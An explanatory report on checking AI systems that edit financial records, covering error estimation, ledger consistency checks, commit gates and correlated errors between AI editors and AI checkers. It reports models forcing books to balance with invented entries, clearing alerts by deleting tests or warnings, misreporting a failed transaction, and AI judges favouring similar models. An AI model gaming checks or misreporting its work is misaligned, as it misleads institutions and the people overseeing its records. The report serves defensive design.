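The bank would see the same results in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone has to check a random sample of the agreements against the source documents. If 299 sampled agreements contained no errors, the shared error rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence, but up to 97 of the 9,700 entries could still be wrong.

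### Estimating the errors nobody found

When biologists can't see every animal in a population, they estimate its size by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second group. If many animals in the second group have marks, the population is probably small. Software engineers adapted this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain in a program or document after people have checked it.

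Suppose a bank checks a batch of its AI editor's work in two ways. A comparison with a challenger finds 80 wrong entries. Staff who haven't seen those results check the same batch and find 60. The two lists have 48 errors in common, so the staff found 48 of the challenger's 80, or 60%. If they find 60% of all errors, then the 60 they found imply a total of 100. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100,

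where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each check found and *m* is the number both found. Between them the checks found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different errors, which leaves an estimated eight.

El-Emam and Laitenberger set the same calculation out as a table with one empty cell:

| | Staff found it | Staff missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger comparison found it | 48 | 32 |
| Challenger comparison missed it | 12 | Unknown |

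The formula estimates the last cell, which the data don't supply, as 32 × 12 / 48 = 8. It assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that an error one check missed is no harder for the other to find.

Now suppose the batch also contains 50 British dates that the editor, the challenger and the staff all read in the American order. Neither check finds any of them, so the counts are still 80, 60 and 48. The estimate is still 100, but the true number is 150, and 58 errors remain instead of eight. A standard 95% interval, about 92 to 108, also misses the true number because it allows for chance but not for errors that neither check can detect.

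This bias also arises when the same errors are hard, rather than impossible, for both checks to find. Both will mostly find the easy ones, so their lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and a larger *m* gives a smaller estimate. If instead a rules engine mostly finds badly formed entries and the staff mostly find misread contracts, the lists will have little in common and the estimate will be too high. With an overlap of 24 instead of 48, it would double to 200.

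*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the method's use in software to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting artificial defects in a program and seeing what share of them testers found. Other researchers objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. In 1973, Basin replaced them with a second tester, whose finds could be compared with the first's. The method reached software inspections, in which people read a document or code to look for defects, in 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The Bell Labs researchers who first used it this way didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. This was a weak test, because inspectors can't judge how many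 defects they all missed.

Briand and colleagues used data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995, in which software professionals looked for defects in requirements documents. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects and was read by six to eight people, so Briand and colleagues could form every possible team of two or more readers and compare each team's estimate with the known total.

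The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the six formulas tested was accurate enough to be useful. The most suitable formula for three inspectors still gave a median estimate 27% too low, and another once estimated 15 times the true number of defects. With four or more inspectors, the formulas that allow some defects to be harder to find than others did best. A bank with one challenger model and one group of reviewers has only two inspectors, fewer than the four needed for a useful estimate.

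Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also got estimates that were too low, and improved them with a correction based on past experience. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* reports a test on student projects whose defects had arisen naturally. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

El-Emam and Laitenberger defend using the method with two inspectors because an organisation usually only needs to decide whether to inspect a document again. Suppose a document has 30 defects, the inspectors find 20, and the organisation wants them to find at least 57%. An estimate of 24 defects would be 20% too low, but the organisation would still be right to pass the document. They simulated 1,000 inspections under each of 48 sets of conditions. The best formula, Chapman's small-sample version of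 the one above, led to better decisions than always passing the document.

This is a fair defence, but even the hardest defects in the simulation had some chance of being found. In the bank's case, the estimate implies that the two checks found 92% of the errors, when they found only 61%. If the bank wanted to find at least 70%, the researchers' stricter threshold, it would pass a batch that it should have checked again. An estimate close to the number of errors already found, such as 100 when the checks have found 92, is therefore no reason to stop looking. A much higher estimate, such as 300, is a good reason to continue, unless the checks specialise in different kinds of error.

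### Cost, and when to replace the incumbent

If settling a disagreement from the source document takes ten minutes, the 300 disagreements in the parallel run take 50 hours. Checking all 10,000 edits would take nearly 1,700 hours, and the time is saved only because nobody checks the edits on which the system and the challenger agree.

A poor challenger can use up this saving. One that is wrong on a tenth of the edits would add as many as 1,000 disagreements, or about 170 hours of review, and the incumbent would be right in most of them. Reviewers who keep finding the incumbent right will be tempted to stop opening the documents. The bank also has to pay for the second system, keep the copy of the record up to date and, if the challenger comes from another vendor, get permission to share clients' contracts with that vendor. Few banks seem ready for this. In a survey of European banks reported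 in McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, 18% had validation standards specific to generative AI and 4% had built dedicated tools for validating it.

In credit scoring, a challenger that clearly does better becomes the new champion. SR 11-7 applied a similar test when a bank changed its own models. The bank was to compare the original and adjusted versions with actual outcomes, and if the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the old one. For AI editors, validators have to use the reviewers' verdicts in place of outcomes.

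Replacing the incumbent is not the only way to use the results, however. The bank could also keep both systems and have people settle every disagreement:

| Arrangement | Errors left in the 300 disputed edits | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent alone | 200 | None |
| Challenger alone | 120 | None |
| Both, with people settling disagreements | 0 | 50 hours |

Any errors that both systems make remain under all three arrangements. Running both removes 120 more errors than using the challenger alone, for 3,000 minutes of work, or 25 minutes per error. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, that is $25 per error, plus the cost of the second system. Lenders may want to pay that to remove errors in rates, dates and amounts, and use only the better system for everything else.

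The number of wins can also be misleading if some errors are more serious than others. If the incumbent's 180 losses were mostly misspelled addresses and the challenger's 100 were mostly wrong interest rates, the bank should keep the incumbent, even if McNemar's test favors the challenger. Before promoting a challenger, the bank should also run the forbidden-change tests that the incumbent had to pass, and check a sample of the cases where the two systems agreed. It can then let the challenger commit a small share of live edits, as lenders do with a new collections policy, while the old system runs on a copy and becomes the challenger.

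## Checking consistency across records

An institution can also check an AI editor without running a second AI system, because many of its records should already agree with each other. Each check tests an invariant, a condition that must hold after every edit, such as total debits equalling total credits. Software can test invariants on every entry at very little cost, while people can usually review only a sample. But these checks only compare records with each other, so records that agree can all be wrong, and the disagreements found give only a minimum number of errors.

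### From one field to several organisations

Format and range checks are the narrowest, because each one tests a single entry. A date of 31 February fails, and so does an interest rate of 65% at a bank that never charges more than 15%. These checks are good at catching garbled text from a bad scan, but they miss plausible mistakes, such as 5.6% entered for 6.5%.

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts, with equal debits and credits. When a borrower pays $9,205.48 in interest, for example, the bank might debit its cash account and credit interest income for that amount. Accountants test the whole ledger with a trial balance, which lists the balance of every account and compares total debits with total credits. The test catches entries made on only one side, or with different amounts on the two sides. Most accounting software now rejects such entries, so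 matching totals are weaker evidence of an AI editor's accuracy than they were of a clerk's when books were kept by hand.

A bank's general ledger often has one account for all its loans, while a more detailed record, called a subledger, lists each loan separately. The loans in the subledger should add up to the balance in the general ledger. If they don't, someone may have posted a repayment in one place and not the other. But the totals still match if someone credits a repayment to the wrong borrower.

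Checking each account separately can expose errors that cancel out in the total. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a Nepalese town in which 100 AI agents earned and spent money. At 41,328 points in time, the agents' balances added up exactly to all the money in the system. The researchers also checked that each agent's balance had changed by the sum of that agent's own transactions. Another check, which compared two counts of the text the models had processed, failed in 18 of 91 runs because one count included malformed output that the other left out. Differences between business records often have similarly harmless explanations, so someone has to investigate them before calling them errors.

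A bank reconciliation compares a company's cash account with a record that another organisation keeps, the statement from its bank. After allowing for payments that haven't cleared yet, the accountant can find payments that the company recorded twice, in the wrong amount or not at all. Trading firms do something similar every day with their brokers' records, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). The survey found no study that plants faults in an AI trading agent's books and then reconciles the books with a broker's records. In one experiment it describes, small changes to an agent's portfolio ledger and other components led to large losses without triggering any risk controls.

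Three-way matching compares a purchase order, a record of the goods received and the supplier's invoice. Suppose a company orders 100 chairs at $80 each, the warehouse receives 90, and the supplier bills for 100. The comparison shows that the $8,000 invoice is $800 too high. Three-way matching also catches invoices for goods that nobody ordered.

Comparing a purchase order, goods receipt and invoice works well because the documents usually come from a buyer, a warehouse worker and a supplier, who are unlikely to make the same mistake. The check is weaker if one AI system reads all three documents and fills in the fields that the software compares. Dhanyamraju and colleagues list an agent that resolves discrepancies between goods receipts and invoices before a company closes its books. If that agent also reads the documents, one misreading could affect both the match and the correction.

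The broadest checks compare names, dates and defined terms across contracts, court dockets and public registers. Software can confirm that a borrower has the same name in the loan agreement, the company register and the lien filing. In the United States, a filing under the wrong company name can fail to protect the lender against other creditors. Software can also check that the 30-day appeal period in a law firm's calendar starts on the date the judgment entered the docket. Within a contract, it can find a term such as "Termination Date" that the parties use but never define.

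The difficulty is knowing which fields should match. The parties to a loan amendment may sign it on one date, the new interest rate may take effect on another, and the registry may accept the filing on a third. An AI editor required to make these dates match would introduce errors into correct records.

### Which checks to give to a language model

Fixed code does arithmetic better than a language model, but comparing contract terms may require a model because the facts are in free text. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six language models sets of invented business documents and planted 23 kinds of contradiction in some of them. The models noticed a contradiction in 80% of attempts and identified the right kind in 72%.

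The models identified 98% of cases where a bank statement's closing balance conflicted with its transactions. They did worst on claims to recover tax that the documents didn't support, identifying 23%. They identified only 60% of cases where an invoice's subtotal, tax and total didn't add up. A line of code would find all of these invoice errors, provided the software had extracted the figures correctly.

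The six models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the strongest available, but newer models also have trouble with reconciliation. Benchek and colleagues report that the best model, Claude Fable 5, earned 59.4% of the points on the 61 reconciliation tasks in the accounting benchmark from Mercor and Ramp. The developers had chosen the tasks to be hard, and this was the model's highest score in any of the four categories.

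### Commit gates

Institutions often run consistency checks overnight or at month end, when a wrong entry may already have produced a bill. A commit gate runs them before an edit takes effect. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, describe a system of this kind, in which the AI proposes changes and fixed code decides whether to accept them. For the loan amendment, it would work like this:

1. The AI editor proposes to change the rate on loan 20714 from 6.0% to 6.5% from 1 March 2026, and cites the PDF. It has no permission to write to the record itself.
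2. Fixed code compares the proposal with the current record. If another amendment has already raised the rate to 6.25%, the proposal relies on an outdated figure and the code rejects it.
3. The code tests the proposal against the declared invariants. These might require that the rate is within the bank's limits and that no other pending change conflicts with this one.
4. If the proposal passes, the code adds it to an append-only log, to which software can add entries but from which it can't delete them. The code then updates the current record from the log. If the proposal fails, the code saves the reason and leaves the record alone.
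5. Bills, emails and public filings wait until the change is in the log.

The system corrects a mistake by adding a new entry that cancels the old one, as bookkeepers do. Both entries stay in the history. Protecting that history from deliberate tampering takes further measures.

A gate can catch errors that format checks miss. In one of Chang and Geng's examples, an agent tries to charge a $250 hotel deposit twice by giving the second charge a new reference number. The gate compares the second charge with the obligation it is meant to pay, finds that the first charge already covers that obligation, and either rejects the second charge or sends it for reconciliation.

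Another rule in Mnemosyne prevents a repair from clearing an alert merely by removing the evidence behind it. Two comparison systems without this rule each accepted 20 such repairs, such as deleting a failing test or suppressing a warning. Mnemosyne accepted none of these and still allowed eight valid repairs. A bank could use the same rule to stop an AI editor from clearing an unmatched payment by deleting it.

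Chang and Geng also added their gate to Temporal, a widely used system for running business workflows. With ordinary safeguards, Temporal completed all four test cases, three of which should have failed. With the gate, it completed only the valid case. In a separate trial with live language models, the gate accepted 24 of the 40 repairs that the models proposed partway through a task and rejected the rest. The extra checks reduced throughput by 5.2% to 6.6%.

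No invalid change got past the gate in any of the tests. A change counted as invalid if it broke one of the rules the gate enforces, so the result shows that the gate worked as designed, but not that the rules covered every danger. Chang and Geng state that their guarantees extend only to the declared constraints, and that hazards outside them "pass undetected". The misdated loan amendment would pass unless the bank had anticipated the problem of ambiguous British dates and declared a rule for it.

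Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, finds the same limit with AI agents that move cryptocurrency. A ledger can preserve the total and verify every signature while it processes "a hundred unintended transfers signed by the correct key". Yin's system is designed to ensure that each session either changes nothing or makes exactly the change that the user saw in a preview, and only once. The last condition matters because an agent in the study had repeated a $200 currency swap after wrongly reporting that the first attempt had failed. But the system cannot check whether the preview matches what the user meant.

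In 60 adversarial test cases, Yin's safeguards raised the pass rate by about 74 percentage points for two models that were quick to make changes, but by only about three points for a more cautious model. A vendor could make the same safeguards look essential or almost useless by choosing which model to test them with. An institution should ask for results with the model it plans to use.

### Errors that leave the books balanced

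AAT Comment, a publication for accounting technicians, warns students that accounts can contain errors even when the trial balance balances. Save My Exams' *Types of Errors (Cambridge (CIE) AS Accounting)* lists six kinds of error that the trial balance doesn't reveal. Most of the examples below are invented, but the compensating error comes from OpenTuition, and the law firm's $23,500 comes from the benchmark by Benchek and colleagues.

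| Error | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody enters a $900 invoice | The supplier's statement |
| Commission: wrong account of the right type | A $500 payment from Ms Khan goes to Mr Kahn's account | Ms Khan's own records |
| Principle: wrong type of account | A law firm books $23,500 of recoverable client costs as its own expenses | The document that lets it recover the costs |
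| Original entry: wrong amount on both sides | A bookkeeper enters an $890 bill as $980 | The bill |
| Complete reversal | A bookkeeper records a $300 receipt as a payment | The bank statement, which differs by $600 |
| Compensating errors | Rent of $210 goes in as $120, and sales of $540 as $450 | The lease and the sales records |

In the last example, the debit for rent and the credit for sales are both $90 too low, so the totals still match. Checking either account against its source documents would reveal the mistake.

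AI systems make errors of this kind too. In another of the benchmark's tasks, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An entry moving the money from restricted to unrestricted funds would balance. Fixed code could require a reference to the donor's letter, but someone would still have to check that the document was a letter from the donor and gave permission.

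### One misreading in four records

The loan amendment produces an error of original entry in January and February, because the bank records too little interest on both sides of the ledger. At 6.0%, the interest on $2,000,000 for February is

2,000,000 × 0.06 × 28/365 = $9,205.48.

At the correct rate of 6.5%, it would be $9,972.60, a difference of $767.12. The table shows how the bank's checks would treat the error.

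| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | 1 March with the calendar, and 6.5% with the bank's limits | Pass |
| Double entry | A debit of $9,205.48 with a credit of $9,205.48 | Pass |
| Servicing system to general ledger | $9,205.48 billed with $9,205.48 of income | Pass |
| Ledger to payment received | $9,205.48 recorded with $9,205.48 received | Pass |
| Contract database to lien filing | 1 March with 1 March | Pass |
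| Contract database to amendment | 1 March with 3 January | Fail, if the checker reads the date correctly |
| Bank's books to borrower's own calculation | $9,205.48 with $9,972.60 | Fail |

All four of the bank's records copy the editor's reading of one date, so comparing them with each other can't reveal that the editor misread it. The borrower's payment comes from outside the bank, but it repeats the error because the borrower paid the amount on the bank's bill.

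Someone checking the source document will catch the error only if they know that the London lawyers write the day before the month. Comparing the bank's records with the borrower's books will reveal it only if the borrower's accountant calculated the interest from the signed amendment. If the accountant copied the amount from the bank's bill, the bank's and the borrower's records will show the same wrong amount.

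If the bank writes to the borrower, "Please confirm that the new rate starts on 1 March 2026", the borrower may agree without checking, and has a financial reason not to object. Auditors sometimes use a blank confirmation form, which asks the other party to supply the figure. The bank could similarly ask the law firm that drafted the amendment, "On what date does the new rate start? Please write the month in words." The bank would need to ask only about amendments with an ambiguous date or a large amount at stake.

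### Entries forced to balance

An AI editor can satisfy a consistency check by making the records worse. Penrose Labs saw this in AccountingBench, its 2025 test of closing a company's books each month. When balances didn't match, some models inserted unrelated transactions to make up the difference. This made the accounts agree but removed the mismatch that might have led someone to the original mistake.

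After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants' balances, according to the Penrose researchers quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Later in the year, the models' balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had fully interpreted the source data, and then had trouble correcting them. Current models are much more capable than those of mid-2025, but a more capable model may also be better at finding a transaction of the right size to make the balances match.

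FinBalance measures a related problem, in which a model's totals don't follow from its own entries. Tumpati and colleagues asked each model to turn a set of documents into journal entries and then report the company's final balance sheet. Software also rebuilt the balance sheet from the model's entries. The table shows how often each balance sheet was exactly right across 480 sets of documents without planted contradictions.

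| Model | Balance sheet the model reported | Balance sheet rebuilt from its entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

For the last four models, the gap was 26 to 41 percentage points. Grok-4.3's gap was small partly because it submitted only 40% as many entries as it should have. Its balance sheet was fairly consistent with its entries, but both were incomplete.

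An institution can remove most of this gap by letting ledger software calculate the totals. Errors in the entries would remain, and entries can add up to a correct total without being supported by the right evidence. On a smaller set of 143 records, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the correct accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Telling the model more firmly to cite its sources reduced that share by 1.4 points, while giving the model only the relevant documents reduced the share by 26.4. The benchmark's main score for entries also ignores the posting date, so an entry with the wrong date can get full marks.

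Tumpati and colleagues then showed three of the models the result of the consistency check. If a model's balance sheet didn't match its entries, software reported the difference in each section, but not the correct figures, and the model could revise its answer once. The share of balance sheets that were exactly right rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

But the same feedback made the models worse at reporting contradictions in the documents. In one case, a business charged a customer no sales tax because of an expired exemption certificate, although a tax notice gave the rate as 8.25%. The right response was to report the conflict and leave the balance sheet empty. With feedback, the share of contradictions that the models identified correctly fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Claude Haiku. There were only 23 such cases, so these falls amount to three,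 four and 12 cases. Gemini's could be chance, but Haiku's is too large to dismiss.

The researchers attribute this to the feedback, which they say pushed the models to reconcile the figures when they should have questioned the documents. When an AI editor can see and satisfy a check, passing it may become the editor's goal. People do this too, and accountants call an entry made only to close a gap a "plug", but an AI editor could make thousands of plugs before anyone reads one.

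The editor should see some of the checks, because feedback helps it fix real mistakes. The institution could show it simple tests, such as whether debits equal credits, and run a separate bank reconciliation after it has finished. A person would then investigate any differences before the editor could make further changes. The editor also needs to be allowed to stop with the books unbalanced. If it passes only when the difference is zero, it would fail for honestly reporting an unexplained difference of $412.17 but pass for inventing an entry to cover it.

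Fixed code can make it harder to enter plugs, which are unsupported amounts added to make records agree. It can require every entry to cite a document, confirm that the amount appears in it, and reject the entry if the document already supports another one. It can also flag entries that exactly match the difference outstanding just before the editor made them. Some flagged entries will be legitimate, because recording a missing invoice for $412.17 also closes a $412.17 gap, so a reviewer has to open the invoice to tell them from plugs.

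## Why a checker with the same blind spots misses errors

A person needs several minutes to check whether an invoice supports an entry, so an institution with thousands of flagged entries may use a second AI model as the checker. The checker helps whenever it correctly reads a document that the AI editor misread. If both misread the document in the same way, the result is false agreement, in which the editor and the checker accept the same wrong entry and nobody gets an alert. How often this happens depends on each system's error rate and on error correlation, which is how much more often the two err on the same items than their separate error rates predict.

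### The formula for false agreement

Suppose an editor and a checker each work out the entry for every document, and each gets 2% wrong. In 100,000 edits, the editor would make 2,000 errors. If the checker's errors were independent of the editor's, both would be wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of edits, or 40, so the checker would expose the other 1,960 errors, or 98%.

To drop the assumption of independence, let *E*₁ equal 1 on edits that the editor gets wrong and 0 on the rest, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the checker. The averages of *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *E*₁*E*₂ equals 1 only when both systems are wrong, so its average is the rate of joint errors, FA. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

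Cov(*E*₁, *E*₂) = FA − *p*₁*p*₂.

The correlation, *ρ*, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) separates the overlap in two models' errors into a part due to inaccuracy and a part due to correlation. If both models have an error rate of 2% and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the first part is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 and the second is 0.3 × 0.0196 = 0.00588. The total is 0.00628, or 628 joint errors in 100,000 edits.

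| Error correlation | Joint errors per 100,000 edits | Share of the editor's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 236 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 628 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 49% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0% |

When both systems have the same error rate *p*, the exposed share simplifies to (1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*). For rare errors, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the share of errors that go undetected is roughly equal to the correlation *ρ*. Even two systems that each err only once in 1,000 edits would share about 30% of their errors if the correlation were 0.3. This overlap also makes capture-recapture estimates of the remaining errors too low.

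The editor and the checker can't both be wrong more often than the lower of their two error rates. A checker that is wrong on 0.5% of edits can share at most 500 errors per 100,000 edits with the editor, however similar the two systems are.

The formula counts edits on which both systems are wrong, so it gives the rate of false agreement only if they are wrong in the same way. If the correct date is 3 January but the editor enters 1 March and the checker enters 1 February, comparing their entries will reveal the error. Whether joint errors match depends on the field. An ambiguous date has one plausible wrong reading, so two systems that get it wrong will nearly always match, while two systems that garble a nine-digit account number probably won't.

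### How alike the errors are

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Some hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In a test of this idea published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately write 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem from the same specification. They then ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers working separately made mistakes in the same places.

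Language models have more in common than those students did, because their makers train them on much of the same public text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. If the 628 joint errors in the two-editor example matched 60% of the time, 377 of them would be false agreements.

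Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for which company made each model. One model from Google and another from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. A bank that used one to edit its records and the other to check the edits would have paid two vendors but gained little independent checking.

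Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of the link with accuracy, since two accurate models will agree on the right answer and the key will mark both wrong. They can't easily explain why models favour one another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to exam questions, without an answer key. The researchers measured how similar two models' answers were with a score called CAPA:

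CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies, so a score of 0 means the models are no more similar than chance. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the link was weaker but still significant, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model scored 41%.

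Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Upgrading both the editor and the checker will therefore usually reduce the number of errors, but the checker may miss a larger share of those that remain.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but recent ones behave similarly. In autumn 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer without writing any reasoning (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*). Jev and three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, rated essays, chatbot replies and conversations against the same written criteria. They picked out 84 ratings on which Jev was both wrong and most confident. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For a similar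 model from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive language models repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors and 80% of the Perplexity model's.

Confident errors are a deliberately hard sample, and human raters disagreed on most of the items with several ratings, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion, which a contract's start date usually is not. The finding still matters because a common way to save money is to accept an AI system's confident answers and send only the doubtful ones to a better model. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this arrangement and found that it cut costs, but with the cheaper language models it improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

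### Nine judges with two effective votes

If one checker isn't enough, an institution could add more and let them vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this helps, using nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people labelled each pair, and the majority's label counted as correct. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

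The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the actual panel. If *k* judges' errors all have variance *σ*² and every two judges have correlation *φ*, the variance of the panel's average error is *σ*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)/*k*. For *n* independent judges it would be *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

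As the panel grows, *n* approaches 1/*φ*, which is about 2.6 here. A hundred judges with the same average correlation would be worth about 2.5 independent votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. On 22 of the 51, the judges chose different wrong labels, so comparing their answers would have flagged the pair. On the other 29, all nine chose the same wrong label. The panel was unanimous on 319 pairs, so its unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. With independent judges, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

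Majority voting was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best judge alone. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An institution needs labelled examples to identify the best judge, but once it has them, it may do better to use that judge alone and spend the rest of the money on people.

Much of the overlap could come from ambiguous sentences, since Kohli chose the pairs to include many that people disagreed about. But on 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. A panel of ten people, simulated from the human labels, did better and was worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the set.

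Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers hardly mattered, leaving the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 votes. Asking the models to write out their reasoning lowered it to 1.94. But all nine judges got the same new prompt each time, so these results don't show whether giving an editor and its checker different prompts would help.

### A more accurate checker or a more different one

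The usual advice is to buy the checker from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this advice by having 15 openly available models from five families judge whether claims were true. The claims were general, such as simple facts, common misconceptions and statements about short passages or film reviews. For part of the study, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. The table shows the results for two types of probe. False agreement here is the share of false claims that both probes in a pair accepted.

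| | Two models from one family | Two models from different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first probe type | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first probe type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second probe type | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second probe type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but barely changed false agreement. This is partly because two families had only one model each, and those two models, which were less accurate than average, could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement for the second probe type was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs.

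Accuracy made more difference to the number of shared errors. Probes shared errors on 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' own yes-or-no answers, after the researchers adjusted both methods to give yes answers equally often. But the probes' errors were no less correlated, and disagreement between two probes still exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

Where a checker comes from matters to a bank as well as how accurate it is, because when errors are rare, almost all the overlap between two systems' errors comes from correlation. Chance explains more of the overlap in the probe results, since the probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of the claims, and at that rate even unrelated systems will often be wrong together. The following table applies the formula to two equally accurate systems with a correlation of 0.3, then shows the effect of improving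 one thing at a time.

| | Both wrong on 20% | Both wrong on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8.8% | 0.63% |
| Halve the checker's error rate | 5.6% | 0.44% |
| Halve the correlation | 6.4% | 0.33% |

At a 20% error rate, the more accurate checker is the better choice, but at 2% it is better to use the one whose errors are less correlated with the editor's. An AI editor good enough to change a ledger without approval should have an error rate closer to 2%, so the advice to look for a different checker suits banks better than the experiment suggests. More accurate checkers may also have errors more correlated with the editor's, as Kim and colleagues found. If the checker's error rate were halved but its correlation with the editor rose to 0.45, joint errors would increase slightly, from 0.63% to 0.65%.

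None of these experiments used ledger edits, and correlations on contract dates could be much higher or lower than on film reviews. Gorbett and colleagues found that false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs of models, and they recommend measuring shared errors on data similar to what the system will handle. A bank that has written 3,000 correct answers to test its editor can do this with little extra work by running the checker on the same documents. If each system is wrong on 2%, each will make about 60 mistakes. Independent systems would share about one of them, and systems with a correlation of 0.3 would share about 19. The method doesn't work for very accurate systems. Two systems that each make one mistake per 1,000 edits would make only about three mistakes each in this test, too few to estimate how often their errors overlap.

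### The consistency floor

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The method uses pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same error. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and the true rate of false agreement can't be below it.

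Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them, so false agreement is 10%. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which the researchers call a flip. A flip involves no contradiction, so it looks like a correct verdict to anyone who doesn't know the answer.

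For the loan amendment, a bank could ask the editor and the checker to judge two claims in separate sessions. The first is that the new rate applies on 15 February 2026, and the second is that it doesn't. The new rate applies from 3 January, so the first claim is true. A model that reads the date as 1 March will reject the first claim and accept the second. If both models make this mistake, they agree with each other and neither contradicts itself, so the floor is zero.

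No analysis of the same answers can solve this, because the two models would give those same answers, and be right, if the rate really did start on 1 March. A low floor is therefore not evidence that shared errors are rare. A model trained to answer consistently will have a floor near zero however often it is wrong. A high floor is more useful because it can rule out a pair of models before anyone has written an answer key.

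On three of the four datasets with suitable pairs of claims, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the provable floor was only 2% to 11%. On the fourth, which consisted of simple facts, less than 3% were false. The guarantee also depends on well-formed pairs. "The rate starts on 3 January" and "The rate starts on 1 March" are not a well-formed pair, because both are false if a later email moved the date to 1 February.

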